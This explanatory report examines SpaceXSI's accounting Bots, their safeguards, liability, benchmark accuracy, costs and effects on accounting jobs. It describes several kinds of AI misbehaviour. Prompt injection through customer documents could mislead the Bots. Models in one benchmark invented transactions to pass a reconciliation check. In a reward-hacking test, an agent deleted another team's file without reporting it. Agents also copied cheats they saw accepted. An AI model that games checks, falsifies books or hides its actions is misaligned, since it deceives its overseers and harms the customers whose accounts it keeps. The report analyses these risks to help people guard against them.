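The ordinary safeguards work whether a person or a Bot reads the message. Before paying a supplier, a company matches the invoice to an order and proof of delivery. Before accepting new bank details, someone calls the supplier on a number already on file, never one from the message. A second person then approves the change. A Bot can prepare all this, but it shouldn't be able to both change bank details and send money to them.

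AI agents add a less familiar risk, which security specialists call prompt injection. An AI model receives its instructions, contracts and emails all as text, so it can mistake part of a contract or email for an instruction. Someone could hide a sentence in a document that tells the Bot to do something its user never asked for. Provisioning Bot, Billing Support Bot and Collections Bot are all exposed because they work with documents or messages from customers. An attacker might want free access, a credit note or another customer's data.

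No current method reliably stops hidden instructions in a document from misleading a model. Auto Review is a partial defence because it doesn't treat text in a document as the user's request. Limits on what a Bot's login can do are more dependable because they still apply when the Bot is deceived. Network controls can also stop a deceived Bot from sending data to an unfamiliar website.

The shared computer weakens these limits. If a hidden instruction misleads a Bot whose only job is to answer emails, and a login for cancelling debts is saved on the same computer, the attacker may be able to use that login too. The separation that guards against a dishonest clerk therefore also limits the damage from a deceived Bot.

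### Who answers for a Bot's mistake?

A Bot is not a legal person, so it can't owe money or break a promise of its own. If Billing Bot overcharges Alder, Alder's claim is against the company that signed the contract.

In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger about a refund. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but SpaceXSI would be unwise to expect a better result if Billing Support Bot promised Alder a discount.

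The chief executive, Elon Musk, and the chief financial officer are responsible for the published accounts. Their certificates cover figures from a Bot just as they cover figures from a clerk. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of $1 million and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the act was wilful. An officer who didn't know about a Bot's error has not committed that crime. The SEC could still act against the company for poor records or inadequate controls without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

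SpaceX's shareholders would find it harder to act. When officers harm a company, shareholders can sometimes sue them on the company's behalf. Under the bylaws that SpaceX described before its listing, only shareholders who together own at least 3 per cent of the shares may sue in this way. In October SpaceX had about 13.6 billion shares, so 3 per cent is about 407 million. Those shares would cost about $43 billion at roughly $105 each, the price implied by Fortune's report in August.

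Texas law, which governs SpaceX, also presumes that officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To win, the shareholders would have to overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Carelessly letting two Bots share a login would probably not be enough.

A company that buys Grok Bot for its own accounting can't pass these duties to SpaceXSI. Its officers still sign its reports, and its customers will complain to it about wrong invoices. The contract may determine whether the company can recover some of its losses from SpaceXSI, so its lawyers should read the liability limits before a Bot sends the first invoice.

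## How well does AI do accounting work when tested?

The accuracy of SpaceXSI's Bots affects how often the company has to answer for a wrong invoice. Researchers have tested AI models on similar accounting work, but not the five Bots. The best models get much of a typical task right but seldom complete a whole task without a mistake. These results apply to the Bots only as far as the models and tasks are similar, and Grok Bot can switch models between requests.

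### A year of one company's books

Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published an early test called AccountingBench in the summer of 2025. Penrose built it from one year of a real business's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The business sold online software, so it would have had customers rather like Alder. Each model had to close the books one month at a time, and Penrose compared the results with a human accountant's.

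In the first few months, the best models, which included Grok 4, produced balances within about 5 per cent of the accountant's, but by the end of the year the gap had grown to more than 15 per cent.

Small errors can build up like this because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. If a model credits Alder's $101,000 payment to another customer in January, Alder still appears to owe the money in February and March. A model may also use old entries as a guide for recording new ones. If it has wrongly recorded one setup fee as a subscription, it may do the same for ten more customers because the first entry looks like company practice.

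Penrose required a model to make its accounts agree with the bank balance before it could move on, which should have limited the damage from errors. But models sometimes passed this check by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones until the totals matched, which accountants would call falsifying the books if a person did it. This hid the original error and added a new one.

AccountingBench tested models that are now more than a year old on one company, and nobody corrected their work between months, so it is a poor guide to how accurate a supervised Bot would be today. The way the errors grew is more relevant, because the five Bots also work from records that other Bots made.

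### Bookkeeping tests from 2026

In July 2026, a larger test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models 160 tasks from ten invented companies. Most of the researchers work for Mercor, which builds tests for AI models, and two work for Ramp, the seller of receivables software. The team had 42 accounting experts write and solve the tasks. A typical task requires the model to find and read seven or eight files, some of which were made to contradict each other. The request usually doesn't name the files, and it doesn't explain methods that a competent accountant would know.

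The experts also wrote roughly 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the answer gives the right total. The main score is the share of criteria that a model's answers meet. The table shows this score for the top three models and for Grok 4.5, which came sixth.

| Model | All tasks | Reconciliation | Data entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 56.4% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
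| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 52.6% | 52.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXSI) | 40.8% | 47.4% | 38.4% |

Reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records and explaining the differences, is the test category closest to Cash Applications Bot's job. Data entry includes posting invoices, which is part of Billing Bot's job. The test has no category for answering customers or chasing late payments.

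The score of 56.4 per cent includes credit for partly correct answers, and an answer can meet ten of its 14 criteria and still leave the accounts wrong. Each model tried each of the 160 tasks eight times. No model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks, or about four, fully right all eight times, and the best model got only 21.5 per cent fully right at least once. For 93 of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any attempt.

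These figures may understate everyday accuracy. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly, so the set has fewer easy cases than a normal working day. They also used an AI model to grade the answers. Its grades matched those of human experts on 97.1 per cent of criteria, but it wrongly failed about 2.6 per cent of the criteria that answers had met. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would lose at least one mark about 30 per cent of the time. The grader therefore probably missed some fully correct answers, although it also passed some criteria that it should have failed.

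Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7, would probably score higher too. But Benchek and colleagues left out every task in which the model would need a person's help. The test therefore can't measure whether a model asks for help when it should, which is a large part of what SpaceXSI expects of its Bots.

#### What went wrong

Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from trouble using software. Most were reasoning errors. The models usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule. In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A Bot could make a similar mistake in billing by treating a salesperson's friendly email as an approved discount.

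An earlier test, *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026), mainly examined whether agents call the right software tool at all, using 1,980 artificial invoice-reconciliation cases. It used models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the best models in July, choosing and operating tools was no longer the main difficulty. This is evidence against the idea that connecting a Bot to more programs will make it a good accountant.

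The software around a model can still affect its results. Benchek and colleagues repeated the test with a setup based on Ramp's own, which blocks repeated actions, checks inputs and lets the model pass parts of a task to helper agents. Grok 4.5's score rose from 40.8 to 48.3 per cent, the only statistically significant change among the eight models they tested both ways. Grok Bot also adds software around its models, so SpaceXSI's accountants may get better results than Grok 4.5 did in the first test.

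#### Contradictions and a different ranking

*FinBalance* (2026) tests work closer to the start of SpaceXSI's chain. A model has to turn invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents into accounting entries, each citing its source documents. The model also has to report contradictions instead of quietly choosing one version. Provisioning Bot needs this skill when Alder's order form shows 200 seats on one page and 250 on another. Some cases involve ASC 606, the revenue standard that governs Alder's setup fee.

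Grok does better in a ranking by DualEntry, a company that sells accounting software. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) ranks a Grok model first, though no model scores above 85 per cent. An earlier round tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, including receivables and bank reconciliation. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported that the best score in that round was 77.3 per cent.

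Averaging DualEntry's figures with those of Benchek and colleagues would be a mistake, because the tasks and scoring differ. A company could support almost any opinion of Grok's accounting skills by choosing which ranking to quote. DualEntry concludes that models are useful but need controls around them. This may well be right, but DualEntry has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells software with such controls.

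None of these 2026 results includes an error rate for ordinary accounting clerks doing the same tasks under the same conditions, so it is hard to say whether a model that gets 85 per cent right would be worse than the person it replaced, or by how much.

### Accountants who already use AI

Field studies instead measure what happens when accountants use AI in their normal work. For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants. They also worked with a company that sells AI accounting software and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The Journal of Accounting Research published the study in 2026.

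Choi and Xie found a 55 per cent increase in weekly client support among accountants who used AI. They also moved about 8.5 per cent of their time from routine data entry to other work and finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The software classified transactions, recorded costs that had not yet been billed, and reconciled accounts. These tasks are fairly close to cash application but have little to do with provisioning or collections.

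The figures don't prove that AI caused the whole improvement. The accountants and firms chose to use it, and those that did may already have been better organised or growing faster. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) also mentions that almost all of the accountants surveyed used the partner company's software, so the survey probably missed people who had tried such software and given it up.

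In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie's early plan was to deal with part of this problem by using the fact that firms received the software at different times. If one firm starts in March and a similar one in September, the second shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the software. The comparison fails if the first firm also hired an excellent manager in March. Choi and Xie therefore also planned an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do set tasks, some with AI and some without. Assigning the AI at random means accountants don't choose whether to use it, although set tasks are less realistic than a normal week's work.

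The accountants in the field study remained in charge of the work, and some supervised the software better than others. Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi teaches, reports that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept an answer the software marked as uncertain. In the survey, 62 per cent of accountants were concerned about errors, according to CFO Dive. SpaceXSI's arrangement goes further than the one Choi and Xie studied, because a Bot is meant to do the job itself and call a person when necessary, so gains from helping accountants are only indirect evidence that it would work.

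### Office work outside accounting

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch graded the models by the standards it applies to people. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

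A second round in November covered six models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models often relied on a first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

Planning a research project is much more open-ended than matching a payment, so the scores are a poor guide to how many payments a Bot would match correctly. But the two models roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability and were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so an accounting team shouldn't choose a model from a general ranking. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If AI reviewers in accounting have the same bias, a Bot that checks another Bot's invoice may approve it too easily.

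### How often do agents cheat?

The transactions that models invented in AccountingBench were a case of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without properly doing the job. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent. Of the 20 models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok 4.7, at 62.8 per cent.

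Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, each of which Gray Swan ran several times. A model with a rate of about 50 per cent could cheat every time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, or about half the time in all of them. The scenarios presumably offer a tempting shortcut, which most invoices do not, so the rate does not mean that Grok 4.7 would cheat on half of its accounting work. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between that model and Grok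 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

In accounting, the temptation would often come from a badly chosen target. If Cash Applications Bot must leave no payment unmatched by Friday, it can comply most quickly by assigning the unexplained $7,300 from "AF Holdings" to Alder Freight. The holding account would then be empty and the bank total would still agree. A better target would count a payment as finished once the Bot had either matched it with evidence or passed it to a person with an explanation.

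Grok Bot switches between models, so the same routine could run on Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely cheats in these tests, or on Grok 4.7, which often does, if Grok Bot can use it. Gray Swan tested the models without Auto Review or the accounting team's own rules, which might stop some of the cheating.

### Four steps at 98 per cent

A score for a single task also says little about a chain of tasks. Let provisioning, billing, cash application and collections each be right 98 per cent of the time. (The figure is invented, and billing support is left out because many customers never ask a question.) If errors at one step are independent of errors at the others, the share of cases that pass through all four without an error is

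0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922, or about 92 per cent.

About 78 of every 1,000 cases contain at least one error, although each Bot on its own makes only 20 errors. For 98 per cent of cases to contain no errors, each step would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

Checks between the steps can reduce the number of cases that end with an error. If a check after each step catches 80 per cent of the errors and somebody corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 2 to 0.4 per cent, and only about 16 cases in 1,000 still have an error at the end. However, a check that also stops 3 per cent of correct steps would cause about 118 needless interruptions per 1,000 cases while catching about 64 real errors.

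One check at the end, instead of four, would also leave about 16 faulty cases if it found 80 per cent of them. But by then the customer would already have received the wrong invoice, and possibly a reminder about it too.

#### When the errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. In practice, the same difficult contract may confuse several Bots. In the extreme case, all four fail on the same 20 contracts in every 1,000 and no others. The share of contracts handled without error then rises from 92 to 98 per cent, so shared errors seem to help.

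Errors that the Bots share do much more harm to the checks. If two Bots read each contract separately and each misreads 2 per cent, with independent errors, both will misread only 4 contracts in 10,000. If they misread the same clauses in the same way, both will misread 200 in 10,000, and the second reading will catch none of the errors.

Benchek and colleagues found tasks on which models from competing companies made the same mistake, so using different models helps less than one might hope. On one task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the total for the whole business. Comparing the invoice with something other than another AI's reading, such as the Deal Desk's list of approved prices, is a more independent check.

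A high average can also hide errors concentrated in unusual contracts. If 900 of 1,000 contracts are standard and never go wrong, and each step is right 80 per cent of the time on the 100 unusual ones, the average accuracy per step is still 98 per cent, but an unusual contract would have only a 41 per cent chance of getting through all four steps without an error. Large customers are more likely to negotiate such contracts, so the errors would tend to fall on the biggest invoices.

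| Situation, with 98 per cent average accuracy per step | Cases per 1,000 with an error left |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checks | 78 |
| Independent errors, a check after each step that catches 80% | 16 |
| Independent errors, one final check that catches 80% of faulty cases | 16 |
| All steps and checks fail on the same contracts | 20 |
| Errors only in the 100 unusual contracts, no checks | 59 |

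#### Bad habits can spread

Bots can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work and could cheat to pass an automated check. Of those that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated.

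The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so these experiments give much better evidence of cause than comparing teams that happened to behave differently would.

Nobody has shown the same effect among accounting Bots, which have different tasks and instructions. But the worry is reasonable, because Grok Bots can message each other and share files. When a supervisor rejects a forced match, it would be sensible to remove it from any chat or memory that other Bots use as an example, and to keep a copy elsewhere for the auditor.

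### What SpaceXSI could measure

SpaceXSI could settle much of this by using its own records to measure wrong invoices, wrongly matched payments, missed escalations, and days until payment. Each measure needs a figure from before the Bots arrived, because an error rate of 1 per cent is an improvement only if the clerks' rate was higher.

A before-and-after comparison could still mislead if prices, customers or staff changed at the same time. Because SpaceXSI is only starting to assign the jobs, it could instead give a random half of new customers to the Bots and keep the other half on the existing process for three months. If that is impractical, it could move groups of customers to the Bots at different times, much as in Choi and Xie's early plan.

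The team should measure the share of invoices with a wrong customer, price, quantity, date or tax amount. Credit notes are an easy starting point but miss errors that favour the customer, so an accountant also has to compare a random sample of invoices with the signed contracts and approved prices. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, the team would need to sample about 2,300 invoices from each period. It should record errors before and after human correction so that it doesn't attribute the reviewer's corrections to the Bot.

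**Wrongly matched payments** are those credited to the wrong customer or invoice. Counting the matches that somebody later reversed gives a minimum figure, and checking a random sample can help estimate how many errors went unnoticed. The team should report the number of unmatched payments beside the errors, because a Bot could look very accurate by matching only the easy payments, or very productive by guessing.

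The team should count missed escalations, which are cases that the Bot finished alone but that a person should have decided. Clerks also miss escalations, so for a fair comparison, an experienced accountant could judge a mix of old and new cases without knowing whether a clerk or a Bot handled each one. The team should report unnecessary escalations too, because a Bot could avoid missed escalations by sending every case to a person.

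The team should count days until payment from the day the customer receives a correct invoice, and should also record how long after the contract was signed that invoice arrived. If the team averaged November's invoices in early December, the result would be misleadingly low because only the fastest customers would have paid. Comparing the share of invoices paid within 60 days avoids this, provided that the invoices compared are all at least 60 days old and have similar payment terms.

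## Does the team save money or jobs?

A comparison of that kind could also measure how much labour the Bots save. Bains and colleagues' only claim about staffing so far is that the Bots let the team handle more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate". This describes slower hiring; it doesn't report dismissals or measure a saving. If the team's work doubled, the claim would be true whether a staff of ten grew to 11 or to 19.

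Slower hiring is harder to observe than dismissals. Large US employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to report a job they decided not to advertise, and the people who would have applied for it never find out.

### How good are the support team's figures?

SpaceXSI's customer support team made a much bolder claim in September. It said its tickets had risen by 175 per cent and it had hired nobody. SpaceXSI wrote that it "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise".

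A rise of 175 per cent means 275 tickets for every 100 before. The baseline is unclear, because SpaceXSI had only just begun to merge its own support staff with Cursor's. If each of the old teams answered 100 tickets a day and the merged team answers 275, that is 175 per cent more than one old team, but only 37.5 per cent more than the two together.

The claim of no new hires covers only one team and a short period. The two teams began to combine on 14 August, 39 days before the post appeared, and few companies could recruit and train many people in that time. In the job advertisement *Support Agent, X Money*, SpaceXSI seeks people to help customers of its payments service by voice, chat and email.

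The figure of 200 is the weakest, because it rests on the company's own guess about what it would otherwise have done. SpaceXSI doesn't explain the guess. If it assumed that staff would grow in line with tickets, the team must have had about 114 people to begin with (200 ÷ 1.75). But staff need not grow that fast, because one answer may do for hundreds of customers who report the same fault. SpaceXSI could also have bought another company's support software or let customers wait longer. Cursor was already using AI to answer support emails in April 2025, when its bot invented a rule about logins. Without Grok Bot, SpaceXSI would therefore probably not have hired 200 more people to answer everything by hand.

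The batch of 204 tickets that a Bot cleared in ten minutes has a similar problem. Bowie and Hopkinson write that staff would previously have spent hours replying one by one, or used a bulk macro, which sends a standard reply to many customers at once. The macro would also have been quick, but it gave staff less control over who received the message, so part of what the Bot added was accuracy rather than saved labour.

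SpaceXSI also wrote that it had resolved tickets for as little as $0.20 to $0.30 each, while other AI support tools charge $1 to $4. The typical gap may be smaller, because this compares the company's best result with a range of ordinary prices. SpaceXSI's figure may also leave out failed attempts, which use up a Grok Bot's allowance, whereas a tool that charges per resolution normally costs nothing when it fails. If each attempt cost $0.25 and only one in four succeeded, each resolution would cost $1. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who check the answers.

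Still, even $1 is less than the $5 in wages that a ten-minute reply costs at $30 an hour. The claim that AI can answer simple tickets cheaply is much easier to believe than the claim about 200 hires.

### Why a low price may hide a high cost

The price of Grok Bot can differ from what SpaceXSI spends to run it. On 1 November, an X user whose weekly allowance had run out four days early asked Elon Musk to reset it. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Musk answered that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue". The next day, *SpaceX reduz limites do Grok Bot após custos 'insustentavelmente altos', diz Musk* (TecStudio, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cut the limits, and that some users had found their weekly allowance used up even though they hadn't used the service.

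Musk wrote that the cost "was" too high, so it is unclear whether it still is. When it announced Grok Bot 1.0 on 2 November, SpaceXSI wrote that it had reduced the resources Bots need to complete a task, but it gave no figure.

SpaceXSI can lose money on Grok Bot because it charges a fixed price for a service whose cost varies. An agent calls an AI model many times during one task, so it needs far more computing than a chatbot that answers a single question. If two customers each pay $30 a month, and one uses $10 of computing and the other $80, SpaceXSI makes $20 on the first and loses $50 on the second. When Grok Bot uses another company's model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, SpaceXSI presumably has to pay that company too.

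A company may accept such losses for a while to attract customers, and Grok Bot has attracted many. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that it had reached 800,000 paid weekly users in early October, twice as many as in September. Musk added that they were using it more each week. That suggests customers find it useful, but because the price is fixed, heavier use raises the cost of serving them without bringing in more revenue from them.

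If all 800,000 paid $30 a month, they would bring in $24 million, about 1 per cent of the AI division's monthly revenue. The true figure could be several times higher, since some customers pay up to $200, but the same subscriptions also cover other products. The division's results are therefore little help in judging whether Grok Bot pays for itself. Osmonbekov reported an operating profit of $431 million for July to September on revenue of $7.56 billion, but much of the revenue growth came from leasing data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

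The five Bots also cost SpaceX whatever rent it could have earned by leasing out the computing capacity they use, even if SpaceXSI's accountants pay nothing for them. Musk aims to divide SpaceX's capacity equally between its own AI products and its tenants, but said that Grok Bot might end up using most of it.

### Current prices and limits

According to Beliūnas's *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (2026), the price of Grok Bot fell from $200 a month to $20 in 15 days in August, as SpaceXAI opened it to cheaper plans. On 12 October the division introduced plans that combine Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid version of X. The $30 plan has the benefits of three subscriptions that used to cost $90 together, and a team seat costs the same as an individual plan, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). Musk made the remark about costs less than three weeks later.

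The table shows the plans in late November, from SpaceXSI's *Pricing*. The last column divides the price by the amount of usage.

| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot | Usage compared with Plus | Price per unit of Plus usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | No | 1× | $8.00 |
| Premium | $30 | Yes | 4× | $7.50 |
| Super | $100 | Yes | 15× | $6.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes | 50× | $4.00 |

SpaceXSI states the allowances only as multiples of the Plus plan, so an accounting team can't work out how many invoices a plan would cover. SpaceXSI could also shrink every allowance without changing a number in the table. Large companies negotiate their own terms.

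All of a user's activity in Grok, Grok Bot and Cursor draws on one weekly allowance, according to Cursor's *Plans and billing*. When it runs out, the user can wait for the next week or pay from prepaid credit. A weekly limit suits accounting badly because a billing team does much of its work in the first days of the month. If January's invoices used up the allowance, Collections Bot might have to wait to send a reminder.

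Customers on some older Cursor plans face the opposite risk. If they have enabled extra usage, the Bot keeps working and they pay for it. A reply to a customer's complaint, *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, confirmed that the system was meant to work this way. Customers can set a monthly limit, but a Bot that passes the limit during a task can still finish that task.

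How long an allowance lasts depends heavily on how people use the Bot. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a software developer with a $200 plan had used 65 per cent of the week's allowance after one day and 99 per cent after three. This is one person's experience on an older plan, and people whose allowance lasts have little reason to post. The likely cause, according to a reply, is that the model rereads the whole conversation each time the user sends a message, which would matter in accounting too.

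Suppose each invoice adds 5,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) to a conversation. If the Bot handles 100 invoices in separate conversations, it reads 500,000 tokens. If it handles them all in one, it rereads the earlier invoices each time, so it reads 5,000 tokens for the first invoice, 10,000 for the second and 500,000 for the last, or about 25 million in total. The actual cost difference would be smaller, because rereading saved text is cheaper and the software may shorten old conversations. Starting a new conversation for each batch of invoices is still an easy way to save money.

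### When would a billing Bot pay for itself?

In September, SpaceXSI wrote that a finance Bot working on procurement had "surfaced tens of thousands of dollars in savings" on software and other purchases. Somebody still has to cancel the subscriptions or negotiate the lower prices before the company saves that money.

Suppose a company sends 2,000 invoices a month. Each takes a person six minutes, so the work takes 200 hours and costs $10,000 at $50 an hour. The company gives the work to a Bot, which escalates 10 per cent of the invoices to a person. These 200 invoices take 15 minutes each, or 50 hours in total, which costs $2,500. The Bot saves money only if running it, maintaining it and correcting its errors costs less than $7,500 a month.

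The $50 hourly rate is reasonable for an accountant at SpaceXSI. SpaceX offered $85,000 to $120,000 a year for a revenue accountant, or about $41 to $58 an hour before benefits and payroll taxes.

The costs of using the Bot can take up most of the $7,500. Suppose the company pays $600 for three Ultra seats. A person spends one minute checking each of the 1,800 invoices the Bot didn't escalate, which costs $1,500. Keeping the Bot's instructions up to date takes 20 hours, or $1,000. The Bot also makes 18 more errors on those invoices than the person did (1 per cent of 1,800), and each takes two hours to fix, which adds $1,800. The total is $4,900, so the company saves $2,600 a month. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

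| Situation | Monthly saving or loss |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions above | $2,600 saved |
| Use costs $3,000 instead of $600 | $200 saved |
| The Bot escalates 20% of invoices instead of 10% | About $470 saved |
| The Bot makes 3 extra errors per 100 invoices instead of 1 | $1,000 lost |
| A clerk on $30 an hour used to do the work, and an accountant on $50 now supervises | $1,400 lost |

The price of the Bot matters less here than the time people spend on it. At a 40 per cent escalation rate, the company would save nothing even if the Bot were free and perfect, because the 800 escalated invoices, at 15 minutes each, would take the original 200 hours. Beliūnas similarly writes that the owner of a badly designed team of Bots pays first for the allowance they waste on coordinating with each other, and then for the growing amount of work that people have to review.

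The six-minute average can also be misleading because a Bot takes the easy invoices and leaves the hard ones. If the hard tenth had always taken 15 minutes each, the rest took an average of only five. If the hard ones take 30 minutes each, the labour for them costs $5,000 after the change, and the most the Bot could save falls from $7,500 to $5,000.

Building and testing the Bot also costs money. If that work took 100 hours and cost $5,000, the company would recover the cost in about two months under the original assumptions, but in nearly 11 months if the Bot escalated 20 per cent of invoices.

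The company might not save even the $2,600. People still spend 136 hours a month on the invoices, including corrections, so the Bot frees 64 hours, less than half of a full-time job. Those hours save money only if the company cuts somebody's hours or would otherwise have hired someone.

The gain is easier to realise in a growing company. If the number of invoices doubled to 4,000, the old method would need 400 hours. With the Bot, people would need 252, assuming that upkeep stayed at 20 hours. That is only 26 per cent more than the 200 hours the old method needed for half as many invoices, which is the kind of result Bains and colleagues describe. The company would also be more exposed to changes in the Bot's price, because it would have far too few people to return to the old method immediately.

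### Is SpaceXSI still hiring accountants?

Job boards carried at least four advertisements for accountants in SpaceX's AI division between June and September 2026. They all predate the announcement of the five Bots, so they can't show whether the Bots have since reduced the need for people.

Three of the advertised jobs overlap with the Bots' work. AuditFriendly lists an accountant who helps with reminders and contacts customers about overdue balances, much like Collections Bot. Future Ventures lists a senior accountant who calms disputes and brings recurring problems to managers with proposed solutions. In AuditFriendly's senior billing advertisement, the job is both to "eliminate manual touchpoints" and to lead, mentor and develop a team of billing and order-management staff. SpaceXSI evidently wanted more automation when it wrote that advertisement, but still expected to have a human billing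 team.

The fourth job is in revenue accounting, which none of the five Bots does. SpaceX also wants that accountant to look for activities to simplify or automate.

None of these advertised jobs suits a new graduate. The revenue job requires at least two years' experience and the two senior jobs at least four, and Future Ventures prefers a candidate with a CPA licence, the main US qualification for accountants. AI may not be the reason. A new department often hires experienced people first because nobody there has time to train beginners.

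### Accountants, clerks and beginners

In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of accountants and auditors would grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, while the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks would fall by 6 per cent. It expected software to take over more of the clerks' routine work and accountants to spend more time on analysis and advice. It still projected about 170,000 openings a year for clerks, because many people retire or change occupation.

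Most of the five Bots' work is closer to that of the clerks. The bureau also expected the number of bill collectors to fall. It made these forecasts before products like Grok Bot existed, mostly by extending gradual trends, so the decline could be faster.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, suggests that AI had already affected young workers. It used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The result covers many occupations, including software development, and is not an estimate for accounting.

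Hosseini and Lichtinger studied about 285,000 US companies in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also from 2025. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted AI relative to those that didn't, mainly because adopters hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. This is the pattern to expect if many companies could truthfully make the same claim as SpaceXSI's accountants.

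Neither study establishes the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic cut back. Companies that adopt AI may have been planning to hire fewer beginners anyway. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no sign that AI had disrupted the US labour market as a whole. All these results can be true, since beginners in a few occupations are a small part of the labour market.

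The United States has had a shortage of accountants. About 55,000 students completed accounting degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, nearly 7 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the American Institute of CPAs. The shortage may be easing, because enrolment in accounting courses rose in 2025. If there are fewer junior jobs by the time these students graduate, there could be too few for all of them.

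### Relief for scarce staff, or the loss of a first job?

The hopeful reading is that the Bots take routine work away from people who are hard to find. SpaceXSI's advertisements give this some support. The accountant in AuditFriendly's collections listing is supposed to be the first to answer customers' payment questions and to help calm billing disputes. If Billing Support Bot answered the simple questions, that accountant would have more time for the disputes. The accountants in Choi and Xie's field study also moved some of their time from data entry to other work.

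Companies are short of qualified accountants, but in many companies clerks do the invoicing and payment matching. Those clerks don't automatically benefit when a Bot takes over invoicing, and a company that needs a tax specialist can't simply promote a clerk who used to match payments.

A company that stops hiring beginners may struggle to replace its supervisors in ten years, because accountants learn by doing routine work. Someone who has matched a few thousand payments can recognise a bank charge, a duplicate or a customer's private discount, which later helps them judge whether a Bot's proposed credit note makes sense. Stanford's account of the field study reports that junior staff were more likely to accept an answer that the software had marked as uncertain, which suggests that supervising AI takes experience.

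No single company has much reason to prevent this. Training a beginner is expensive, and the beginner may leave for a competitor, so each company would rather hire people someone else has trained. Changes to licensing make the problem more pressing. In 2025 Ohio and several other states passed laws that let people with a bachelor's degree qualify as CPAs after two years' experience, instead of one year's experience and an extra year of study. Ohio's new route opened on 1 January 2026. These routes should attract more students, but only if the students can find a first job where they can gain the experience.

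The gloomier reading seems more likely over several years for the kind of work the five Bots do. Their tasks are those of clerks and beginners, and a growing company can more easily avoid hiring beginners than dismiss anyone. SpaceXSI hasn't published enough about its accounting staff to show whether this is happening there.

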